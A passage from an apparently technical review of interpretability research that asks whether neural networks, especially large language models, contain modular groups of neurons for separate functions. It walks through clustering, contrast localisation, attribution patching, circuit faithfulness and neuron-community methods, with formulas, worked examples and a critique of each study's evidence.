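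Results for language models were no more favourable. Golechha and colleagues trained a version of Gemma on chemistry questions and found hardly any specialisation by category, with or without separated clusters. The model with separated clusters also performed worse. Their GPT-2 results are hard to use because they give opposite interpretations of them. In the main text, they report that only one or two separated clusters could each handle most examples alone, but in an appendix they report that three often could.

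Separating the clusters made circuits smaller. For each class, Golechha and colleagues removed connections from the CIFAR-10 network that were not needed for that class. Ordinary networks needed on average 61% more parameters per class than networks with separated clusters. The forbidden links between clusters are too few to explain this difference alone. Golechha and colleagues count 1,024 of them among 271,424 parameters. A layer of 64 by 64 weights in four equal clusters actually has 3,072, but that is still only about 1% of the network.

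A likely reason is that separation also reduces the number of weights needed in earlier layers. If a class depends on one cluster of outputs, and those outputs receive input from only 16 of the 64 neurons before them, most of the weights into the other 48 are unnecessary for that class. The smaller circuit is easier to study, but it does not necessarily perform a sub-task that a person would recognise.

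### When separate modules acquire separate functions

In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) used small artificial networks with precisely controlled structure to study when structural modules develop specialised functions. They found that structural modules do not in general guarantee specialised function, and this held across several measures of specialisation. Modules specialised only when the features of the environment were meaningfully separable, and more readily when resources were tightly limited. Results were similar across variations in network design.

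These conditions help explain the other experiments. Two independently chosen digits are clearly separable, and pruning, which limits the number of connections, widened the gap between networks trained on sums and their shuffled copies. Chemistry questions from different categories may draw on much the same knowledge of language and chemistry, so there was little reason to expect separated clusters to divide them by category. This interpretation was made after the results were known, and the experiments differ in many other ways.

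Béna and Goodman also found that specialisation changes as a network processes its input, depending on when information passes between modules and how much can pass. A module might respond only to its own input at first and to both inputs later. A screen that averages each group's score over all steps could miss such a module or describe it wrongly. This matters more for a network that works in repeated steps than for a classifier that passes an image through its layers once.

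Clusters in the weights are therefore reasonable evidence of separate functions when the sub-tasks use different inputs, as with the two digits. They are much weaker evidence when different operations use the same inputs, or when a researcher knows only that the clusters are well separated. In those cases the clusters can suggest which groups to test, but to get evidence of function, researchers have to remove each group and check whether the network loses the expected ability and little else.

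Networks assembled from known parts would allow a stricter test of a screen. A researcher could train one network to read the left digit, another to read the right digit and a third to add, then join them and hide the order of the neurons. Adding links between the parts in controlled amounts would make the groups steadily harder to find. The three independent networks that Watanabe and colleagues used are the easiest version of this test. Because the researcher would always know the correct groups, they could count how many the screen missed and how many of its high-scoring groups were wrong.

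## Starting from a named task: the neurons a language model needs for it

A researcher can also start with a description and look for neurons that fit it. Csordás and colleagues did this with weights when they trained masks for addition and multiplication. In large language models, the search usually has four steps:

1. Choose a function, and collect texts that require it and control texts that don't.
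2. Score every neuron by how closely it is linked to the function.
3. Keep the neurons with the highest scores, often the top 1% or fewer.
4. Remove them, and measure the harm to the chosen function and to others.

Every ranking has a top 1%, so the first three steps produce a group for any function, even one that the model does not perform in any particular place. The evidence comes from the fourth step, where removing the group should do more harm than removing random neurons and should harm the chosen function much more than other functions.

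Language models predict the next token, a word or part of a word. Most are transformers, in which each layer has two parts. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part contains neurons like those in the MNIST networks. Both parts add their output to a list of numbers, the residual stream, which passes from layer to layer. Some researchers rank the feed-forward neurons and others rank the numbers in the residual stream, so the resulting groups are not directly comparable.

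### Localisation by contrast

Neuroscientists locate the language areas of a person's brain by comparing its activity when the person reads sentences with its activity when they read lists of made-up words. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) applied the same contrast to 18 language models. They recorded the residual stream after every layer as each model processed 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words. This gives 131,072 units in a model with eight billion parameters. Each unit's t value is the difference between its average activations on the two kinds of text, divided by the standard error of that difference. The researchers called the 1% of units with the highest t values the model's language network.

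The researchers then ablated these units in ten models and compared the effect with ablating three random sets of the same size. Removing only the top 0.125% lowered scores on three collections of language tests by 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random units. With the top 1% removed, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating the word "fool", but it completed the phrase correctly when the researchers removed random units instead.

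This is good evidence that the units matter, but not that they serve only language. Like the brain's language areas, they respond less to equations and computer code than to sentences. But people with damage to those areas can often still do arithmetic, whereas AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without its language units fails at any task put to it in words, because it cannot understand its input. The units could equally be ones the model needs for everything.

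The results for other functions were mixed. For demanding reasoning, the researchers compared hard arithmetic problems with easy ones to select units, then tested the models on mathematics questions at five levels of difficulty. Removing the selected units should hurt performance most on the hardest questions, but it did so in only three of ten models. For social reasoning, they compared stories about people who hold false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs or maps. On questions about what characters believe, the results were positive for four of ten models.

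These failures are weak evidence that the other models have no such groups. The social contrast used only ten stories of each kind to choose among many thousands of units, so it could have selected units that differed by chance instead of the relevant ones. AlKhamissi and colleagues also used only one benchmark for each function and tested no model above 13 billion parameters.

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, dispute even the language result. Some units have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and merely storing these large values imprecisely can ruin a model's performance. Hanna and colleagues argue that a search for differences in activation tends to select these outliers, and that setting their activations to zero would make performance collapse for reasons unrelated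 to language.

The objection is weaker against t values than against raw differences. Multiplying all of a unit's activations by 20 leaves its t value unchanged, so size alone doesn't put a unit at the top of the ranking. Outliers could still rank highly if they respond consistently to the contrast, and random sets would usually contain fewer of them. Comparing the language units with random units of similar activation size would show how much of the damage comes from outliers.

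The comparison with random units also depends on how many units the researcher removes. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, identified the units that models use for particular grammatical rules. In the 2025 preprint of their paper, removing the top 0.5% of units lowered performance on BLiMP, a collection of paired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, by 5.34%, compared with 0.97% for random units. Removing the top 5% lowered it by 15.17%, compared with 12.72% for random units. Removing that many units does so much general damage that the choice of units makes little difference.

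### Attribution patching

A contrast between two kinds of text finds units that respond differently to them, whether or not the model uses that difference. Attribution patching also takes into account a neuron's effect on the answer. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, used it to rank feed-forward neurons:

1. Write pairs of problems that differ in one detail and have different answers. For example, "The keys on the table" requires "are", and "The key on the table" requires "is".
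2. Run the model on both versions, and record every neuron's activation at the last token before the answer.
3. Compute the gradient for each neuron, which is how fast the model's preference for the first answer over the second changes as the neuron's activation changes.
4. Multiply the gradient by the difference between the neuron's activations on the two versions.
5. Add up the results over all pairs for the task, and keep the top 0.1% of neurons.

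The score for one pair is therefore:

attribution = (activation on original − activation on alternative) × gradient

Suppose a neuron's activation is 2.0 for "keys" and 0.5 for "key", and its gradient is 0.4. Its attribution is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.6, which estimates how much the preference for "are" would fall if the activation dropped to its value for "key". The attribution is zero if the neuron responds equally to both versions, or if it responds differently but has no effect on the answer.

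Measuring the effect exactly would take more than a million runs of the model, one for each neuron. The estimate takes two runs and one backward pass, which computes all the gradients at once, but it assumes that a neuron's effect is proportional to the change in its activation. Hanna and colleagues, who apply the same idea to the connections between parts of a model, report that the simple estimate is often inaccurate, so they use gradients from several points between the two versions. Ablating the selected neurons can show that an estimate was too high, but it can't find neurons that the ranking missed.

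The pairs also limit what the method can find. One of Han and colleagues' pairs is "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =". A neuron that responds to subtraction in general would be about equally active on both, so it would score close to zero even if the model could not subtract without it. The top-scoring neurons carry the detail that changes the answer, and they may be only a small part of the mechanism.

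### Forty-six tasks in four domains

Han and colleagues tested six models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks in four domains that neuroscientists associate with separate networks in the human brain. Twenty tasks covered formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), eight covered language, and physical and social reasoning had nine each. The researchers kept only pairs of problems where the model answered both versions correctly. For each task, they listed between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons, depending on the size of the model.

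They first measured the overlap between lists, which is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. It averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. For lists of 1,311 neurons, these overlaps correspond to about 300 and 76 shared neurons. Two lists drawn at random from the whole model would share one or two.

Tasks in different domains therefore overlap considerably in the neurons they need, and even two tasks in the same domain share only a minority of their neurons. In these models, a domain is a set of tasks whose neurons overlap more than usual, rather than a single fixed group of neurons.

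The researchers also clustered the tasks by overlap, without giving the algorithm the tasks' domains. The clusters matched the four domains well, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. This supports the choice of domains, but it does not show that the tasks naturally form four groups, because the researchers had set the number of clusters to four.

The second test was ablation. While a model worked on one task, Han and colleagues replaced the activations of another task's top neurons with those the neurons would have had on the alternative version of the current problem. This pushes the model towards the wrong answer, so it does more damage than replacing activations with averages. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks were from the same domain and 2.5 points when they were from different domains. The table gives the results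 by domain.

| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy drop on other tasks in the domain | Accuracy drop on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

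The average of 25.9 points mostly reflects formal reasoning because that domain has the most tasks. It accounts for 380 of the 580 combinations in which one task's neurons are removed during another task from the same domain. If each domain had equal weight, the average would be about 19 points.

Social reasoning gave the weakest result, and its ablation effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.074). Removing neurons that belonged to other domains lowered accuracy on social tasks by 3.7 points, nearly half as much as removing neurons from other social tasks. The main evidence for a distinct social group is therefore overlap, which was significantly higher within the domain than outside it. AlKhamissi and colleagues also found mixed results, so social reasoning is the least well supported of the four domains.

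Language shows the clearest separation. Removing its neurons hardly affected other domains, whereas removing AlKhamissi and colleagues' language units disabled nearly everything. The difference probably arises from how the researchers chose the two groups and how many units they removed. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared sentences with strings of non-words, which differ in almost everything a model might do with text, while Han and colleagues' pairs usually differ in one small detail.

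Even so, "language" may be too broad a name for what the second group does. Five of the eight language tasks depend on singular and plural forms. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that different types of grammatical agreement use the same units, so part of the overlap within the language domain may come from neurons for grammatical number.

The highest-ranked neurons are also the most specific to a domain. Using the top 5% of neurons instead of the top 0.1% separates the domains less, with overlap of 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them.

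### A weak model and shared vocabulary

Tasks in the same domain use similar words and formats. Social problems mention people and feelings, while physical problems mention objects and materials. Neurons that respond to these topics could produce the same pattern of overlap even if they play no part in reasoning.

Han and colleagues first addressed this by repeating the analysis on GPT-2-small, an old model with 124 million parameters. It does well on the language tasks but usually gives the same answer to both versions of a reasoning problem. Its overlap was 2.67 times as high within domains as across them, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the large models. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.57. They conclude that the separation depends on whether the model can solve the tasks and is not a property of the texts.

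This control is weaker than it seems, because attribution patching ranks neurons by how much they contribute to the difference between two answers. If a model gives the same answer to both versions of a problem, that difference is small and the ranking may be mostly noise. GPT-2 could then fail to show the four domains even if shared wording produced them in the large models. A fairer comparison would use only problems that both GPT-2 and the large models solve.

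As a second, more direct control, Han and colleagues measured how similar the problems themselves are in four ways and clustered the tasks by each measure. The measures used weighted word counts, averaged word vectors, a model that represents the meaning of whole sentences, and the numbers that Qwen2.5-32B, one of the six models, assigns to tokens before its first layer. Agreement with the four domains ranged from 0.04 to 0.39, with sentence meaning the highest, and was well below the 0.78 for neuron overlap.

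They also tested whether tasks in the same domain share more neurons than equally similar tasks in different domains. Tasks in the same domain do share more, by 0.38 to 0.47 standard deviations with three of the measures. With sentence meaning, the difference is only 0.14, but still significant. Similarity of content may therefore explain part of the overlap, but probably not all of it.

These four measures cover the problems but not the answers. The neurons come from the last step before the answer, where a model may already be preparing the word or number it will produce. Arithmetic tasks might therefore share neurons for selecting digits, whatever the calculation. Comparing tasks that have the same kind of calculation but different kinds of answer would help show whether shared neurons reflect the calculation or the answer.

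*NEAT* (Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra, 2025) ranks each neuron in GPT-2-large by how much switching it off changes the probabilities of a list of words, such as words related to hate. This method has a similar difficulty, because it could place neurons that help produce those words above neurons that recognise a hateful sentence.

### Formal and functional uses of language

Ablation shows only that a group is necessary for a task, so Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits that are also sufficient. They wanted to know whether models separate formal tasks, which concern grammar, word forms and word meanings, from functional tasks, which involve using language to reason, recall facts or keep track of a situation.

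They studied five formal and five functional tasks in five models with two to eight billion parameters. Their main circuits consist of connections between attention heads and whole feed-forward parts. To test a circuit, they ran the model on the original problem but gave everything outside the circuit the activations from the alternative problem. They then computed its faithfulness:

faithfulness = (circuit's score − score on the alternative) / (whole model's score − score on the alternative)

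Suppose the whole model's preference for "are" over "is" is 0.8 on the plural sentence and −0.8 on the singular one, a difference of 1.6. If the circuit's score is 0.6, it is 1.4 above the singular score, so its faithfulness is 1.4/1.6, or about 0.88. The researchers kept the smallest circuit that reached a faithfulness of 0.85 for each task.

The circuits did not form a single group for formal language. The median overlap was 0.15 between two formal tasks and 0.11 between a formal and a functional one. Functional tasks might share connections with formal tasks only because the model has to read the question, so the researchers also tested sums written in symbols and copying random tokens. Their average overlap with the formal tasks was similar, at 0.09.

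A different measure gave more support for the distinction between formal and functional tasks. When the researchers used one task's circuit to perform another task, median faithfulness was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional tasks, but only 0.01 to 0.05 between the two kinds. Clustering the tasks by these results put all the formal tasks together. The two kinds separated more clearly when the circuits consisted of whole components or single units instead of connections.

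The two measures can disagree because overlap counts every connection equally, while a few shared connections may account for most of the performance. Hanna and colleagues regard faithfulness as a valid measure for this reason. But a faithfulness of 0.11 means that the circuit for one formal task typically recovers only about a tenth of the model's performance on another, so formal tasks resemble each other without sharing one mechanism.

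Han and colleagues found a much sharper division between language and reasoning. They used larger models, compared only the top 0.1% of neurons, and tested language tasks that are more alike, since only two of Hanna and colleagues' five formal tasks depend on singular and plural. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell which difference matters most.

Narrower categories can also lack a mechanism of their own. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports a localised, shared mechanism for sentences such as "What did Mary eat?", where the first word stands for the thing eaten. It finds no unified mechanism for words such as "any" and "ever", which normally need a negative or similar context, although linguists also treat these as a single phenomenon.

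### What the ranking and the name leave out

The ranking method can change the conclusion as well as the list of neurons. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, tested several claims of this kind on 17 models. They found neurons selective for particular languages, and ablating them revealed an asymmetry between languages, but its direction reversed when they ranked the neurons by a different method. This result suggests repeating such experiments with a second ranking method, although it is not a direct replication of AlKhamissi and colleagues or of Han and colleagues.

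A ranking can also miss neurons because of the criterion it uses. When Wu and colleagues ranked neurons by their linear correlation with the size of a number, they found only neurons whose activation steadily rises or falls as the number grows. A criterion that allowed other patterns revealed, in every model, hundreds or thousands of neurons that respond most to mid-range numbers. A researcher who used only the first ranking might have concluded that such neurons did not exist.

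Choosing the best neurons from a large number also exaggerates how selective they are. In one model, Wu and colleagues selected the neurons that best distinguished particular concepts, such as Paris, from other text. On the examples used to select the neurons, the gap between the concept and other text was about six standard deviations. On new examples it was about two, and for several concepts the neurons did no better than neurons selected for made-up concepts. Han and colleagues avoid this problem in their ablations by testing each group on tasks other than the one used to select it.

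A larger limitation is that this approach can only find neurons for functions that someone has thought to test. Han and colleagues could not have found a group for a function outside their 46 tasks, and a function that people have no name for would never appear on such a list. The approach also requires a test that the model passes, with paired examples that isolate the function. Such a test is easy to build for subject–verb agreement but much harder to build for something like deciding how cautiously to answer.

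Even a group that passes every test may have no short explanation. The name of a task describes what the researcher tested, which may not match what the neurons do. Formal reasoning, for instance, includes adding numbers, checking syllogisms and following loops in code. The neurons that these tasks share might store intermediate results, compare possible answers, or do many small things that no single sentence covers. Removing them could lower accuracy by the same amount whichever of these they do.

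## Searching language models without naming the function first

A researcher can search without a list of tasks by running a model on a large amount of ordinary text, recording which neurons matter at each point, and looking for sets that repeatedly matter together. Shilov and colleagues at Goodfire did this with Llama-3.1-8B and found thousands of such sets, which they call communities. Arora and colleagues had shown that a small set of neurons can account for one chosen grammatical task. The new question is whether the same small sets recur across text not selected for any task.

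### From ten million prompts to a graph

Half of the ten million prompts come from educational web pages, a quarter from Wikipedia and a quarter from mathematical web pages. The researchers added about half a million prompts, such as computer code and quiz questions, aimed at behaviours that they expected to depend on few neurons. Each prompt is a piece of text that breaks off, and the model predicts the next token. At the last token of the prompt, the researchers compute a score for every feed-forward neuron:

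attribution = |activation × gradient of ln p(ŷ)|

Here ŷ is the token to which the model assigns the highest probability, p(ŷ). The score estimates how much ln p(ŷ) would change if the neuron's activation were set to zero. Unlike Han and colleagues' attribution patching, it doesn't need a second problem with a different answer, so it works on any text. Because the score is an absolute value, neurons that lower p(ŷ) can rank as high as neurons that raise it.

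For each prompt, the researchers keep the five neurons with the highest attribution in each of the first 30 layers. They leave out the last two layers, where attribution is spread over more neurons. To check that the ranking finds relevant neurons, they used neurons in layer 18 that Feucht and colleagues had already linked to arithmetic by a slower method. The 40 neurons in that layer with the highest average attribution included 17 of the 28 known neurons for addition and 14 of the 15 for questions about weekdays. A random 40 of the layer's 14,336 neurons would usually include none.

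The next step is a graph that links neurons which appear in the top fives of the same prompts. Raw counts would mislead, because a neuron that matters on a tenth of all prompts will often appear alongside any other popular neuron. The researchers therefore use a z-score, which measures how far a count exceeds what the two neurons' popularity would produce by chance. They describe the score in words and print no formula. A standard version is:

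z = (n_ab − E)/√E, where E = n_a × n_b/N

Here n_a and n_b are the numbers of prompts on which each neuron appears, n_ab is the number on which both appear, and N is the total number of prompts. By chance alone, the number of joint appearances would have a mean of E and a standard deviation of roughly √E. With five places per layer and ten million prompts, the average neuron appears on about 3,500 prompts. The table applies the formula to three invented pairs.

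| Pair | Prompts for each neuron | Expected together | Observed together | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two average neurons | 3,500 | 1.2 | 11 | 8.8 |
| Two very common neurons | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 101,000 | 3.2 |
| Two rare neurons | 100 | 0.001 | 1 | 32 |

Shilov and colleagues keep a link between two neurons if z is at least 8 and the neurons appear together on at least five prompts. Of these pairs, only the average pair would get a link. The common pair's z is too low, although its neurons appear together thousands of times more often. The rare pair has a high z, but its neurons appear together only once.

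Correcting for popularity doesn't remove every misleading link. Suppose two neurons each matter on 100,000 prompts, all from mathematical pages, and are independent of each other within those pages. Mathematical pages supply a quarter of the ten million prompts, so both neurons will matter on about 4,000 of the same prompts. The formula gives an expected count of only 1,000 because it assumes each neuron is equally likely to matter on any of the ten million prompts, so z is about 95. The link then reflects a shared subject, much as photographs that contain both bicycles and helmets can link unrelated neurons in an image classifier. The communities are therefore only candidates until they are tested by ablation.

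### Communities at six resolutions

To divide the graph, the researchers use the Leiden algorithm, a standard method of community detection. It starts with every neuron in a community of its own and moves neurons between communities whenever this raises a score. It then treats each community as a single point and repeats the process. The score they chose, called the Constant Potts Model, is:

score = sum over communities of (total link strength inside − γ × number of pairs inside)

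The resolution, γ, sets how strong the average link in a community must be for the community to be worth keeping together. Six neurons form 15 pairs. If their links add up to 1,500, the community scores 1,500 − 64 × 15 = 540 when γ is 64, while six separate neurons would score zero. When γ is 128, the community scores −420, so the algorithm would break it up. The number of communities follows from γ, whereas spectral clustering requires the researcher to choose the number of groups.

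No single resolution suits every function, so the researchers ran the algorithm with γ set to 32, 64, 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 and pooled the results. They discarded communities with more than 128 neurons. They also set aside 17 "always on" neurons, each of which was in the top five on more than a fifth of all prompts.

This procedure favours pairs of neurons that appear only together. With the standard formula, such a pair has a z of about 3,160, the square root of ten million, whether it appears on a hundred prompts or a hundred thousand. Two neurons that often appear together but also appear with many others get a much weaker link. Neurons that serve one narrow purpose together will therefore form communities more easily than neurons with broad roles, even if the purpose is rare.

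### Three ablation tests

The researchers tested the communities on another ten million prompts from the same sources. On each prompt, they considered every community with at least one neuron in the top fives. For each one, they chose a set of layers containing members of the community and ran three tests that each set some activations at the last token to zero.

| Test | Neurons set to zero in the chosen layers | Divergence needed |
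|---|---|---|
| Community necessity | The community | At least 0.7 |
| Layer necessity | All except the always-on neurons | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All except the community and the always-on neurons | At most 0.2 |

Divergence here means Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the damaged model's predictions are from the original model's. If p is a token's original probability and q its new one, the divergence is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all tokens. It is zero when the predictions don't change. If the original model was certain of one token, the divergence equals −ln q for that token, so a divergence of 0.7 means the token's probability has fallen from 1 to about 0.50, and 0.2 means it has fallen to about 0.82.

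The layer test excludes sets of layers that hardly affect a prediction. A model would make the same prediction after losing most of the neurons in such layers, so almost any group would look sufficient. The test also shows that the always-on neurons cannot produce the prediction alone, because the prediction changes while they stay in place.

A community counts as explaining a prompt if it passes all three tests in the same set of layers. The researchers list the layers that contain its members in order and test every run of consecutive entries, from single layers to the whole list. A community with members in six layers therefore has 21 chances to pass on each prompt.

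### The six neurons behind "an"

One community passed the tests on 20,339 prompts, and 99.7% of them end in "an". This shows that the community has a specific role, but not how reliably the model uses it after "an". The researchers therefore drew 8,000 prompts ending in "an", whether or not the community had passed the tests on them. They intervened on the community's six neurons, which are in six layers between layer 2 and layer 14.

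| Change in the six layers | Median divergence | Mean change in probability of the top token |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the six neurons | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| Remove all but four always-on neurons | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| Keep the six and the four always-on neurons, remove the rest | 0.053 | 0.08 |

The top token originally had an average probability of 0.57, so a change of 0.42 is large. After "Diagnostic services play an", the intact model's top prediction was "essential", with a probability of 0.75. Without the six neurons, its top prediction was "crucial", which is ungrammatical after "an". Predictions hardly changed for a few prompts, especially common expressions such as "to give you an example", where the words before "an" may be enough to predict the next word.

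Removing six neurons did more harm than removing nearly all the neurons in the same layers, possibly because the other neurons promote words that fit the meaning, whatever their first letter. With only the six removed, the others would still promote words such as "crucial", and nothing would counteract them. The published tests do not check this.

Removing six randomly chosen neurons left most predictions almost unchanged. This is a weak control, because most of the 86,016 neurons in these layers do little on any given prompt. Removing six other neurons with high attribution on the same prompts would be a stronger control. The sufficiency result is more impressive, since it holds with 86,006 neurons removed.

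During that test, all the attention heads and the feed-forward neurons in the other 26 layers still work. The six layers also work normally at every earlier token, and attention can carry their results to the last token. These parts of the model therefore already determine what the sentence is about and which words would suit it. The six neurons add a preference for words that start with a vowel. This sub-task is narrow, but a person can describe it, and there is strong evidence that these neurons perform it.

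### Redundant voting

To see how the six neurons work together, Shilov and colleagues took 100 prompts on which the community had passed. They removed every other feed-forward neuron in the six layers except the always-on ones, and tested all 64 combinations of members. L14 below means the member in layer 14.

| Members kept | Mean divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
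| L14 and L5 | 0.07 |
| L5 and L12 | About 0.2 |
| All except L14 and L5 | 0.65 |
| L14 alone | 0.68 |
| L2, L8 and L13 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

L14 is the strongest member, since it removes most of the damage by itself. But the other five do almost as well without it, and even L5 and L12 can replace it fairly well. The neurons contribute unequally to the same result, and several combinations of them are enough to produce it, which the researchers call redundant voting.

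This redundancy could arise from simple addition, without some neurons serving only as backups. Suppose that the log-odds of a word starting with a vowel are −5 without the community, and that each of its six neurons adds 2. With all six, the log-odds are 7 and the probability is 0.999. Losing one neuron lowers the probability to 0.993, losing three lowers it to 0.73, and losing all six lowers it to 0.007. Every neuron in this invented example always contributes, but the first losses barely change the probability because it starts so close to 1. The real neurons do not all contribute equally, so the example shows only that this kind of redundancy requires no special arrangement.

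In a seven-neuron community that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron in layer 23 raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37, and the other six could not compensate. A community can therefore pass the tests because of a single neuron.

### What the other communities do

The communities cover many small operations. The table gives examples, with the model's top prediction before and after the researchers removed the community.

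| Function | Neurons | Prompt | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose "is" or "are" after "there" | 9 | Ten cards are put into five envelopes so that there | are (1.00) | is (0.65) |
| Multiply | 42 | Prime factorization: 799 = 17 x | 47 (1.00) | 43 (0.51) |
| Copy a name | 7 | malware camouflages as Delta.exe … should check the | Delta (1.00) | location (0.85) |
| Choose the ending of an ordinal | 21 | Last updated date: 22 | nd (1.00) | th (0.99) |
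| Promote "each" in "each other" | 6 | farmers often come together to help | each (0.81) | their (0.67) |
| Hold down "fraction" | 2 | we could conceivably give | fractions (0.21) | fractions (0.74) |

The multiplication community also handles division and unit conversion, as when the model continues "112km (" with a distance in miles. This is good evidence that the community does more than respond to one format. The two neurons in the last row keep the model from overusing the word "fraction", a function that a researcher would be unlikely to put on a list of tasks.

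The researchers had a language model assign a type to each of the 5,281 communities at resolution 256 that explained at least ten prompts. Common phrases such as "make up" accounted for 42.3% of these communities, and suppressing particular words for another 19.5%. Grammar accounted for only 2.9% of the communities but 15.3% of the prompts they explained, because choices such as "a" or "an" occur constantly. Retrieval and computation, which include arithmetic and copying, covered 2.9% of those prompts. The researchers acknowledge that the labels may be inaccurate, but their plot of community sizes also suggests many small operations on words. Communities in the plot's densest region have fewer than ten neurons in two or three layers and often handle common phrases or single tokens, although other communities extend across about 15 layers.

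### How much of the text the communities explain

Shilov and colleagues count a prompt as explained if at least one community passes all three tests on it. By this definition, the communities explain 10.3% of held-out prompts. The figure falls if the community must pass in several layers at once or contain fewer neurons.

| Minimum number of layers | Largest community allowed | Prompts explained |
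|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 neurons | 10.3% |
| 4 | 128 neurons | 8.7% |
| 12 | 128 neurons | 3.3% |
| 1 | 16 neurons | 6.7% |
| 8 | 16 neurons | 2.5% |

"Explained" has a limited meaning here. At the minimum, the community accounts for what the feed-forward neurons of one layer contribute to one prediction. The other 31 layers and all the attention heads could still account for most of that prediction. In the copying example, attention has to bring the name forward from earlier in the text, and the researchers did not test how the community interacts with the heads that do this.

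Each prompt also gives the communities many chances to pass, and a single success is enough. With five top neurons in each of thirty layers, there are 150 top neurons. Each can belong to one community at each of six resolutions, so up to 900 communities could qualify for testing, most with several possible runs of layers. Using held-out prompts shows that the communities work on new text, but it doesn't correct for the many chances, because the search over communities and layers is run separately on every prompt.

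The correction comes from a control that goes through the same search. In a smaller experiment with one million discovery prompts, the researchers took the communities that had explained at least one prompt and shuffled neurons between them within each layer, so the shuffled communities had the same sizes and layers as the real ones. The first 10,000 real communities explained 9.94% of prompts, and the shuffled ones explained 2.91%.

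Nearly a third of the coverage is therefore possible without the right grouping. The tests may still be correct in these cases, because if one neuron accounts for almost everything that a layer contributes to a prediction, any group that contains it can pass in that layer. The remaining seven percentage points are better evidence of real groups. The shuffled groups are a much harder comparison than six random neurons because they consist of neurons that already mattered somewhere.

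The researchers don't report a figure for shuffled groups across four or twelve layers. A shuffled group would rarely contain the right neurons in many layers at once, so chance probably contributes less to the 8.7% and 3.3% than to the 10.3%. The two lower figures therefore support the claim that the neurons work as groups more directly, although how much chance contributes to them is unknown.

The always-on neurons are a smaller concern. They cannot produce the predictions alone, since the layer test leaves them in place. But the sufficiency test never removes them, so it does not show that a community would suffice without them. For "an", four of the ten neurons that preserved the prediction were always on. These four may have a general role, such as keeping activations in a normal range, or they may help determine the word.

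Two other choices made little difference to the coverage. The researchers selected the six resolutions from 14 candidates for giving the highest combined coverage on the held-out prompts, which could have inflated the result. But the discovery prompts led to the same six, with coverage of 10.2%. The smaller experiment reached 9.94% without the extra prompts aimed at particular behaviours, using only ordinary web pages and Wikipedia.

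The 10.3% figure could also be too low. The method looks only at the last token, so it cannot find a group in which some neurons process the numbers in "2+5=" as they appear and others add them at the end. At each resolution, a neuron can belong to only one community, which may split groups that share members. Pooling resolutions helped considerably, since the best single one explained 5.7% of prompts. A prompt also cannot count as explained if removing the tested layers barely changes the prediction. The figure describes what this search found, not how much of the model consists of small groups.

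### Modules of fifty thousand neurons

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, searched for much larger groups of neurons. They divided all of a model's feed-forward neurons into five to 20 modules while dividing a collection of texts into the same number of groups, aiming for each module to be unusually active on its own group of texts.

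The collection contained 8,400 instructions and questions, with 1,200 in each of seven categories: coding, mathematics, linguistics, knowledge, translation, ethics and writing. The search did not use these categories. For every neuron and text, the researchers averaged the absolute activation over all tokens. They then standardised the averages for each neuron, so a value of 1 means one standard deviation above that neuron's mean over all texts.

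Their objective multiplies two quantities:

L = ξ × B

The first, ξ, is the average standardised activation over all pairs of a neuron and a text that belong to the same module. The second, B, rewards modules of similar size. If module k has u_k neurons and s_k texts, and there are K modules:

B = K/(1/(u₁s₁) + … + 1/(u_K s_K))

Suppose there are 100 neurons, 100 texts and two modules. Dividing the neurons and texts equally gives B = 2,500. Putting 99 neurons and 99 texts in one module and one of each in the other gives B of about 2. The unequal division would need an average activation 1,250 times as high to make up the difference, so the search will not return very small modules.

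The algorithm starts from an ordinary clustering of neurons and texts. It goes through the neurons one at a time and moves each to the module that gives the highest L, then does the same for the texts. It repeats both steps until nothing moves. This finds a good division but not necessarily the best one.

In Qwen2.5-7B, the largest of the three models tested, the new algorithm's ten modules had a ξ of 0.70, compared with 0.64 for k-means. Their L was 25.2 million, compared with 16.9 million for the best of the five existing clustering methods. The new algorithm maximises L, so its higher L is expected and is little evidence about the modules' function. B was 35.9 million, close to the 37 million that ten equal modules would give. The model has about 530,000 feed-forward neurons, so a typical module has roughly 53,000.

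In a second evaluation, Yu and colleagues represented each text by K numbers, its average activation in each module, and trained a simple classifier to predict which of the seven categories the text belonged to. With 15 modules, the classifier was right on 82.4% of new texts, compared with 79.1% for modules from k-means and 14.3% for guessing. The modules clearly carry information about the kind of text, but their advantage over a standard method is small. Yu and colleagues also did not compare them with random groups of neurons, which may carry some of the same information.

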